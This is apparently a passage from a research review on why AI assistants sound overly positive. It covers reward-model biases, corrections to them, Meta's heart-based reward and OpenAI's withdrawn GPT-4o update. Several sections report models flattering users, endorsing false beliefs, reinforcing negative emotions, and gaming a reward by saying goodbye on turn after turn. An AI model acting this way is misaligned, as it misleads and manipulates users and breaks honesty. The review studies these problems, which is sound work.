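Some of GPT-4o's lead may come from its longer sentences, because VADER adds up the values of the words. Dunlap and McCoy's sentence and character counts for each set of interviews work out at about 60 characters per sentence for people, 68 for Gemma, 73 for Llama and 92 for GPT-4o. (They label GPT-4o's total as words, but that would make its average sentence 92 words long.) The sentiment scores follow the same order. If scores rose in proportion to length, human sentences as long as GPT-4o's would average about 0.21, which would account for more than half of the gap. This is a rough estimate, as the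 average scores may also include the tweets.

A model can also score near the human average while writing unrealistic content. The models' invented life stories often included poverty, gangs and absent fathers, which Dunlap and McCoy identify as stereotypes. These passages probably lowered the scores, so Gemma and Llama may have ended up near the human average partly because they exaggerated hardship.

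The three models in that study came out in 2024. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, some of them newer, talk in simulated chatrooms. They then compared the messages with two collections of human conversations. The models' messages scored significantly more positive on VADER than the human ones in every comparison but one. The exception was OpenAI's o3, which matched the human score in conversations about topics such as politics and sport.

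The human conversations weren't especially gloomy. In one collection, pairs of paid strangers got to know each other while playing simple characters. The models also used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people, which suggests the difference went beyond a few extra cheerful words.

o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, both reasoning models that work through a problem before they answer, scored lower than the other six. Bian and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make a model less eager to please. Alternatively, these models' training may have relied more on rewards for correct answers and less on rewards for likeable ones. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the models differ in many other ways.

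Chatrooms may also exaggerate how positive a single reply would be. When Bian and colleagues used one of the Llama models and varied the number of participants from 2 to 32, the tone became steadily more positive in groups larger than five. One cheerful message may prompt another, so a small positive bias in each model could make the group very cheerful.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when models revised people's argumentative essays, they increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%, as measured with a list of emotional words. Human revisions typically changed each by less than 5%. The models' edits leaned positive, but they also made the essays more emotional in general.

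In fiction, the positive lean affects the plot as well as the wording. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites an earlier finding that model-written stories were "homogeneously positive" and had less tension than human ones. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by mapping which characters appear together. It counts a link between two characters as positive if they meet mostly in positive scenes. The models' stories had tight groups of characters joined by positive links, while the human stories had denser negative links.

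These comparisons show that positive text is still common in newer models, though how common depends on the model and the task. They can't show which stage of training makes the text positive.

### Scoring each stage of training

Open models let researchers test each training stage separately. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for fiction with OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They used four versions of a 32-billion-parameter model: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after DPO, and the final model. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check.

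The researchers cut off 3,353 human stories at four different points and had each version write the rest. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*. A classifier then assigned one of 28 emotions to every sentence, and the researchers grouped the emotions into families. For the *New Yorker* stories, the proportions were roughly as follows:

| Writer | Conflict | Surprise and curiosity | Neutral |
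|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Base model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Final model | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote far more conflict than people did, and the final model wrote far less. Li and colleagues found that warmth and sadness both stayed fairly stable after supervised fine-tuning, while neutral sentences became more common. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports a similar shift in summaries. A story with fewer arguments and no more affection could still get a higher sentiment score, so a rising score doesn't necessarily mean a model has become more cheerful.

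The change between the base model and the next version is hard to interpret. The base model saw only the story so far, while the tuned versions also received instructions to continue it in the same style. The base model also wrote much longer sentences, which have more chances to include something dramatic. Its sentences for the *New Yorker* stories averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 for people and for the version after DPO. The three tuned versions all received the same instructions, so comparisons between them are more reliable.

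Even these comparisons don't test RLHF in the strict sense. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data for OLMo 3's DPO stage. A heuristic selected the better reply in 125,000 pairs, and a GPT model judged another 125,000. Any change at this stage would therefore reflect how the heuristic and the GPT model chose replies, and people might choose differently.

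The DPO stage can nevertheless make a model much more likely to agree with its users. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found a similar increase in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, where a measure of agreement with a stated opinion rose from 19 to 42 points. Neither study measured the tone of the responses.

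Repeating the book-review experiment on these models would test tone more directly. Wu and colleagues considered an earlier OLMo model but found that it couldn't reliably write a coherent review. OLMo 3 can write the second half of a short story, so it can probably write coherent reviews too. Both OLMo 3's and Tülu 3's developers have published the versions from immediately before and after DPO, so researchers could make the comparison that they couldn't make with Llama 2.

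## What reward models score highly

Testing the reward model is a more direct way to find out why assistants sound upbeat, because human preferences affect tone in RLHF only through its scores. If those scores make assistants too positive, the reward model should score a cheerful reply higher than an equally good one in a plainer tone.

Several studies have found that reward models tend to score positive text higher. It is hard to say how much of this is bias, because the positive reply is often also the better answer. Researchers have developed ways to correct reward models for other biases, such as favouring long replies, but no one has published tests of the three methods described below on sentiment.

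### One-word answers

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the best of the 2-billion-parameter models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code, as a reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 replies each, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

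One Gemma-based reward model gave its highest score to the reply "LOVE", followed by "felicity". Near the top were also "wonder", "hope", "joy", "bliss" and "sonder", which means the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. A Llama-based reward model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and gave high scores to "life", "imagination" and "opportunity".

The two models differed even more in their lowest scores. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words such as "Hitler" and "murderers", while the Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, so a low score doesn't always reflect a word's sentiment. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words often appeared in replies that raters had rejected as unsafe.

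The researchers measured sentiment with two word lists: Bing, which marks words as positive or negative, and AFINN-111, which rates them from −5 to +5. On both lists, positive words scored higher on average than negative ones. The researchers then fitted separate lines to the positive and negative AFINN words to see how much the reward rose with each extra point of sentiment. The slope was steeper for positive words in 8 of the 10 reward models, and in 9 of 10 when the prompt asked for the "best" thing instead. In these models, the reward differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones.

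A reward model would do the same if it only judged how well each word answered the question. "Pleasant" is a weak answer and "love" a strong one, but "annoying" and "murder" are both simply wrong.

Results from the opposite question support this explanation. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher than positive ones. The slope was also steeper for negative words on average, although only 5 of the 10 models showed this. Reward models therefore don't add a fixed bonus for positive words, and much of the original result arises because positive words suit a positive question.

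There may still be a smaller tilt towards positivity. The expected difference in slopes appeared in nine models for "best" but only five for "worst". Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring replies, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For the best thing ever, the search turned a row of x's into a garbled message about "authentic Love". For the worst thing, it produced text that began "PHD HERE", described the matter as debated and impossible to measure, and named nothing bad. The researchers suggest that the reward model may favour avoiding negative sentiment even where negative sentiment would be appropriate. But they ran only a few of these searches, all on the small Gemma-based model.

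In a search for high-scoring, very short answers, the top reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing contained "LIFE" and scored 9.4, while the top reply to one asking for the worst thing contained "regret" and scored 4.6. This difference is weak evidence that reward models favor positive responses, because they learn from comparisons between replies to the same prompt, which doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable.

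Some of the positive tilt may come from the language model that a reward model is built from. The reward models scored common words higher than rare ones, which Christian and colleagues think may be left over from training on ordinary text. Positive words may be more common in English, so the effects of word frequency and sentiment are hard to separate. For the "best" prompt, all ten models gave common words higher scores, but only two still clearly did so after the researchers accounted for sentiment. For the "worst" prompt, seven models favored common words before that adjustment and eight did after it.

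#### Comparing the scores with people's choices

People's rankings provide a better baseline than word lists. On the website EloEverything, visitors see a pair of things, people or concepts and choose which they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected about 1.8 million choices from roughly 12,500 users, then had the reward models score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

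People ranked the universe first and gravity seventh, while the reward models ranked both around 320th on average. Five of the ten models ranked "unconditional love" first, and most of the items near the top were feelings or similar concepts, such as hope and happiness. Reward models may therefore rank pleasant feelings higher than people do, even when both are given a positive question.

However, the visitors weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures. Their question was also vaguer, so someone might rank gravity above love because life couldn't exist without gravity. The reward models also didn't rank every terrible thing at the bottom. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

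#### Asking which reply is worse

Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may be less sensitive to differences among negative answers partly because raters are usually asked to choose the better reply rather than the worse one.

The idea comes from research on how people choose. Suppose one holiday has wonderful scenery but a high price and a long journey, while another is unremarkable in every way. People asked which they'd prefer tend to choose the first, but people who have to cancel one also tend to cancel the first, because the question draws their attention to its drawbacks.

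The researchers didn't test whether this happens with raters. They only changed the question given to reward models that other developers had already trained. When raters compare two replies, choosing the worse one also identifies the better one, so the wording of the question would matter only if it changed which reply they judged better. To test this directly, researchers could ask one group of raters which reply is better and another group which is worse, using the same replies, and then train a reward model on each group's answers. Rewards built from users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, would need a separate test.

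### The same reply in two tones

Most assistant replies are longer than one word, and changing "love" to "regret" changes the answer as well as the tone. Comparing two versions of a reply that differ only in sentiment would be more informative. In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues tried to create such pairs by asking GPT-4o to reverse a reply's sentiment and change nothing else.

GPT-4o often made other changes anyway, such as correcting typos. The researchers therefore had it rewrite each reply twice. For a positive reply $y$ to prompt $x$, their estimate of the effect of sentiment is

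$$\delta = r\big(x,\, y_{-+}\big) - r\big(x,\, y_{-}\big),$$

where $y_{-}$ is the negative rewrite and $y_{-+}$ is the result of rewriting that version to be positive again. GPT-4o has edited both versions, so the effects of its usual corrections should cancel out.

The researchers tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos to the reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

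The method works only if the incidental changes are similar in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the sentiment.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found a larger effect of sentiment than a simple comparison of average scores for positive and negative texts had shown. But much of the apparent advantage of long replies disappeared. Differences in length or spelling therefore probably don't explain why positive text scores higher.

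The study prints ten examples from Anthropic's preference data, each with a positive and a negative rewrite, and gives scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. The positive rewrite scores higher in eight examples, and the two tie in one. In the remaining example, a reply about cigarettes, the negative rewrite ("suffering from" a cigarette a day) scores slightly higher than the positive one ("enjoying" a cigarette a day).

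But several rewrites changed more than the tone. In a reply listing vegetables, "popular choices" became "unpopular choices", which changes a factual claim. In another, bouillabaisse went from a "wonderful" example of a seafood soup to a "disappointing" one, and the score halved, from 0.102 to 0.051. Anyone asking for a good seafood soup would find the second reply less useful. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that some neutral text in this dataset has no clear sentiment to reverse. They also tested film reviews, which suit the method better because a review can be good whether it praises the film or criticizes it.

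#### Sentiment in Anthropic's preference data

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect from existing replies. They used 160,800 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data and a small reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained partly on those pairs. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each reply for features such as helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and sentiment. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward when the others stayed the same.

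*SEAL* (2024), a longer version of the paper, estimates that each step from negative to neutral to positive added 0.77 points to a reply's score, compared with 1.08 for being helpful and 2.09 for being harmless. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a positive reply would beat an otherwise similar neutral one about 68% of the time. KL-penalized training could make this advantage much larger.

Much of this advantage existed before the reward model was trained on Anthropic's data, so Anthropic's raters can't be its only source. An earlier version, which OpenAssistant had trained on three other datasets, already gave 0.59 points per step, equivalent to a 64% chance of winning. The preferred replies in Anthropic's data were only slightly more positive than the rejected ones, with an average sentiment of 0.21 compared with 0.13 on a scale from −1 to +1.

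Revel and colleagues also tested the effect of changing a reply's wording. They chose 1% of the pairs at random, about 1,600, and told the language model Mistral 7B to rewrite both replies, changing only vocabulary and grammar and keeping the meaning, intent and intensity of every sentence. *SEAL*'s introduction says that rewriting entries in a more positive tone often made the reward model disagree with people, but the instructions, which the paper prints in full, didn't ask for a positive tone. Some replies became more positive by accident, and others became less positive.

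The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. The researchers then took the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels hadn't changed and examined their three remaining features: coherence, eloquence and sentiment. Only changes in sentiment significantly predicted where the reward model would switch from agreeing with people to disagreeing.

The odds of a switch were 1.13 times as high if the preferred reply had become less positive, and 1.12 times as high if the rejected reply had become more positive. (The paper's text uses "chosen" in the second case too, but its notation refers to the rejected reply.) Multiplying the odds by 1.13 would raise a 10% chance of switching to only about 11.2%.

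The results are consistent with a bias towards positive text, but they have two weaknesses. The researchers assumed that people would make the same choices after the rewriting, and did not ask anyone to compare the new replies. The sentiment labels were also unreliable. When Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B labelled a sample of the same data, they largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about harmlessness, but their sentiment and eloquence labels correlated weakly or not at all with GPT-4 Turbo's.

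### Correcting a reward model

A developer who found that a reward model overvalued cheerfulness could change its training data, modify the model, or construct the reward differently. Researchers have tried all three approaches to correct other biases.

#### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, but not sentiment. They used the double-rewriting method to create pairs of replies in which one had more of a feature than the other, then asked people to choose between them. In 39.4% of cases on average, four reward models gave the higher score to the reply that most people had not chosen.

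The reward models had apparently exaggerated slight patterns in their training data. When only one of two replies contained jargon, for example, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Yet on the new pairs, the reward models disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Reward models could similarly exaggerate the small difference in sentiment between preferred and rejected replies in Anthropic's data, even before reinforcement learning begins.

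To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither reply showed the unwanted feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the rejected reply, and the researchers trained the reward model to keep scoring the preferred reply higher. This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left RewardBench scores almost unchanged. The results varied widely between features:

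| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Of these features, sycophancy is the closest to a positive tone. In the study's example, a plain answer about the benefits of exercise becomes "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", followed by more praise for the question. Before training against sycophancy, the reward models already chose sycophantic replies slightly less often than people did, so the training widened the gap.

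A correction for positivity could fail in the same way if the reward model didn't already overvalue positivity. The correction might penalize warmth that people reasonably want, such as encouragement for a nervous student.

The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These general-purpose language models chose the sycophantic reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Correcting the reward model wouldn't be enough if a developer also used judges like these to label the training data.

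#### Changing the reward model as it scores

Retraining requires new examples for each bias. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, instead altered the reward model's internal activity while it scored a reply. They looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with a reply's length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. They then fixed each of these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at its median value so that it contributed the same amount for every reply.

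Of these features, exclamation marks are the closest to cheerfulness, though people also use them in anger. One reward model, FsfairX, identified the better reply 90.8% of the time when that reply had more exclamation marks, but only 71.1% when it had fewer. The intervention raised the 71.1% to 72.2%. These two percentages fit a set of 97 pairs, so the improvement is one pair. The other reward model, GRM, stayed at 85.6% when the better reply had fewer exclamation marks.

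The method helped more when Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to label preference data. Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on labels from the corrected GRM had a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 37.5% when the labels came from the original GRM. The win rate measures general quality, so the gain doesn't show that the replies became less cheerful.

#### Scoring separate behaviours

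In Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, the reward comes from a rubric, a list of behaviours that a language model scores separately. The researchers derived 329 items from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for behaviour $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The researchers estimated the first set of weights from rankings by the language models they planned to train. A developer can inspect these weights, change them, or restrict their signs. For example, if raters tend to choose flattering replies, an unrestricted fit may give flattery a positive weight. Requiring the weight to be zero or negative prevents the reward from directly encouraging flattery, even when a positive weight would better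 predict the raters' choices.

The experiments used three language models with 12 to 20 billion parameters. They covered political lean, the balance between helpfulness and harm, sycophancy and gender bias, but not sentiment. Gaebler and colleagues found that their fitted reward encouraged sycophancy. Penalizing sycophancy made the trained models substantially less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of training. When the preference labels contained gender bias, ordinary reward models largely reproduced it, while the model trained with the rubric picked up much less of it.

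A rubric could be more precise than a penalty on sentiment scores, which would treat deserved praise and empty reassurance alike. This rubric has separate items for feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft, so a developer could use it to discourage false comfort without rewarding cruelty. The researchers didn't report an experiment on this.

### When one bias replaces another

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with two older ones that correct only for length. One subtracts a penalty for every character, and the other estimates the effect of length by regression and removes it. The researchers used each corrected reward model to label preference data, trained Gemma 2 9B on the labels with DPO, and counted the exclamation marks in its replies:

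| Correction to the reward model | Marks per reply, GRM | Marks per reply, FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Length penalty | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Length regression | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Neuron intervention | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Before this training, Gemma 2 averaged 0.42 exclamation marks per reply. With GRM, the length penalty shortened replies by 22% but increased exclamation marks by about a third. It had no similar effect with FsfairX. The averages are all below one per reply, so a few replies with many exclamation marks could account for much of the difference.

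The labels make the result harder to explain. With the original GRM, the preferred reply had more exclamation marks in 68% of the pairs where the counts differed. The length penalty reduced this to 59%, yet the model trained on those labels used more exclamation marks.

The solution to the KL-penalized objective shows how one bias can replace another. Suppose that length and cheerfulness vary independently in the reference model's replies, and that the reward is the sum of a score for length and a score for cheerfulness. If $\beta$ stays the same, removing the length score doesn't change the optimal level of cheerfulness. But developers sometimes adjust $\beta$ to reach a fixed KL divergence, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-2 to write happy text. Removing the length score then makes the optimal replies more cheerful, because more of the fixed divergence goes toward cheerfulness.

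For example, suppose both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward weights length twice as heavily as cheerfulness. Training then raises average length by $2t$ and average cheerfulness by $t$, at a KL divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2}(4t^2 + t^2)$. With a target of 10 nats, $t$ is 2. If the developers remove length from the reward but keep the target, the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2$, and average cheerfulness rises by about 4.5 standard deviations instead of 2, although its weight in the reward hasn't changed.

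Substitution can also happen at a fixed $\beta$ if the features are correlated. If shorter replies tend to be more cheerful, a penalty on length will also favour cheerful replies. Shinoda and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1, so such a correlation might explain their result, but they didn't test for one.

Reber and colleagues studied a reward model that the company NCSOFT had designed to correct several biases in another reward model, FsfairX, including its preference for long replies. They estimated that the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and that the new model may have accidentally started to penalize complexity.

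A rubric with many items should make such side effects easier to spot, because a developer can see which other scores change, but it doesn't remove them. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the reward for helpfulness, the trained models also became more harmful. The researchers trained their models to imitate the highest-scoring reply from a fixed set of candidates. Reinforcement learning lets a model search more widely for replies that score well, so it could expose weaknesses in the rubric that imitation did not. For example, a developer who penalized cheerful wording might get a model that flattered users in a neutral tone.

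## Training on users' approval

Companies that run popular chatbots can train them on users' reactions as well as the choices of hired raters. Users give huge numbers of thumbs-ups and hearts for free, but nobody tells them to check the facts first or to ignore a pleasant tone. In 2025 Meta reported that its model became more cheerful when trained on such reactions. OpenAI released a model trained partly on users' ratings and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

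Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' replies, suggest that users like enthusiasm. The site's operators had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the replies into five categories by tone, ignoring whether the subject was happy or sad. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these votes don't isolate the effect of tone, since better models may also be more enthusiastic. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to "roast" them. Some of the preference may therefore be for expressive replies, whether positive or negative.

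### Meta's "Love" reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these hearts into a reward. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in their second week. Hearts also tended to go to encouraging messages, so the reward favoured a warm tone from the start.

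Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the researchers built a dataset of one million replies in which 10% had one. They included up to ten turns of the preceding conversation with each reply, then trained a small Llama 3 model to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart.

Unlike raters in ordinary RLHF, the users had not compared two replies to the same prompt. A heart might reflect the user's good mood or an earlier reply, so it is harder to learn what people liked. Still, when the researchers discarded one reply from each pair in a set of Anthropic's preference data, their reward model was only 3% less accurate.

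The Love reward model gave a higher score to a reply that had received a heart than to one that hadn't about 85% of the time. Its average scores also closely tracked how often users had given hearts to ten earlier versions of the chatbot. However, it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward. The weight on the Love reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

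| Result | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many.

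A sentiment classifier rated the Love-trained models' replies as more positive, and the researchers noticed more exclamation marks and cheerful language. Average length changed by no more than 2%, so longer replies don't explain the result. Because the three versions differed only in the weight on the Love reward, this is better evidence of causation than the comparison between Llama 2 and Llama-2-chat. But the paper doesn't give the classifier's scores, so it is unclear how much more positive the replies became.

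The models also became less helpful. Han and colleagues report losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. The larger drop was 0.25 points, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means raters would prefer a typical reply from the version without the Love reward about 56% of the time.

The oddest side effect was that the models kept saying goodbye. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. A cheerful farewell was therefore a high-scoring ending that the model could add to almost anything, like the weddings in OpenAI's earlier experiment. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. With the larger weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear.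 Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The Love reward model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but safety violations still rose slightly.

Hearts are a narrower signal than the preferences used in most RLHF. Han and colleagues warn that using the Love reward alone would give too much weight to "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone". The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The experiment shows that rewarding this kind of approval makes a model more cheerful, but a reward based on users' judgements of coding help, for example, might have a much weaker effect.

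### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

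Users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

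The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it, and employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were more likely to come back each day. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to its over-the-top validation. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it decided to trust the users' response. The trial was a poor way to find the problem because it measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged.

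OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the worst effects and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day. It said it would add sycophancy tests, treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release, and let volunteers try some updates early.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough if the company measures satisfaction by whether people return. The withdrawn version did well on that measure during its trial, and Meta found that users who gave more hearts were more likely to stay.

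The episode is weaker evidence of cause than Meta's experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that each "may have played a part". Restoring the earlier version didn't separate their effects either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, released in March, was among the versions OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

### How a bias in labels grows

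Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias in people's choices becomes a larger bias in a model's behaviour. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. For a reply $y$ to such a prompt $x$, $A(x,y)$ is 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. A model's sycophancy is its average rate of endorsement:

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{false}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big]$$

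Here $D_{\text{false}}$ is the set of prompts with false beliefs. For a single prompt, let $p$ be the share of the reference model's replies that agree with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over those replies, and $m_0$ the average over the rest. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty strength; the formulas here keep the usual meaning.) At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the share of agreeing replies changes by

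$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. If $\beta$ is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the condition is approximately that agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

That difference in reward comes from the labels. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters' choices exactly, the difference in average reward equals the average of $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$ over every pairing of an agreeing reply with a correcting one, where $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply in that pair. Comparisons between two agreeing replies don't affect this difference.

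In one of the study's prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and wrongly guesses that it can. Suppose the reference model agrees in 20% of its replies and raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 55% of the time. If all agreeing replies are equally good, and so are all corrections, the difference in reward is 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 65%. If raters preferred the agreeing reply only 45% of the time, the same training would lower the rate to about 3%.

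When training is stronger, the average reward can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the rest are so clear that they score 5. Corrections then average 0.5, so very light training slightly increases agreement. But with stronger training, at $\beta = 1$, the excellent corrections become most of the replies, and agreement falls from 20% to about 4%.

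Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. The correcting replies had the higher average score for most prompts, but the agreeing replies scored higher for roughly 30% to 40%.

The researchers then had a supervised model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The same supervised model also became more sycophantic after RLHF. Most studies of tone lack this kind of before-and-after comparison.

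Comparisons with base models also suggest that tuning increases agreement. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's wrong guess. They counted how often each model switched from a correct answer to the one the cue suggested. Llama 3.1's base model switched 11 times, and its tuned version about 5,950 times. Three other model families showed a similar pattern, but Qwen 2.5's base model switched even more often than its tuned version. The tuned models had other training besides RLHF, so these results don't isolate RLHF's effect.

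### From agreement to positive tone

The same mathematics applies to any yes-or-no property of a reply, so $A$ could record whether a reply is very positive. Suppose a model writes very positive replies 20% of the time and neutral ones otherwise, and the reward reflects the 64% win rate from Chatbot Arena. Training would raise the share of very positive replies to 31% with $\beta = 1$ and to 99% with $\beta = 0.1$. These figures assume that tone alone caused the votes, which Chatbot Arena's data can't establish.

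The experimental results don't carry over so easily. A reward for agreement may favour opposite replies for users with opposite views, whereas a reward for positivity favours upbeat replies for everyone. Both would favour the same cheerful reply to an optimistic user, but they would favour different replies to a pessimistic one, like the user who had given up on the basil plant, because an upbeat reply contradicts that user.

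Meta's and OpenAI's accounts suggest that training on users' approval can make a model either more reassuring or more likely to reinforce negative emotions. Meta's paper gives two replies to a user who was having a bad day. Both are sympathetic, but the one with the higher Love score adds that tough times are temporary. OpenAI's withdrawn model might have reinforced the user's unhappiness instead. A sentiment score would be more likely to detect the reassurance than the reinforcement.

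Praising users is closer to a positive tone than agreeing with them is. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that repeating a user's false claim and praising the user, as in "You are fantastic", are separate behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what users have produced or proposed. A model can do that without changing its position on any factual question, so a test of agreement could miss it.

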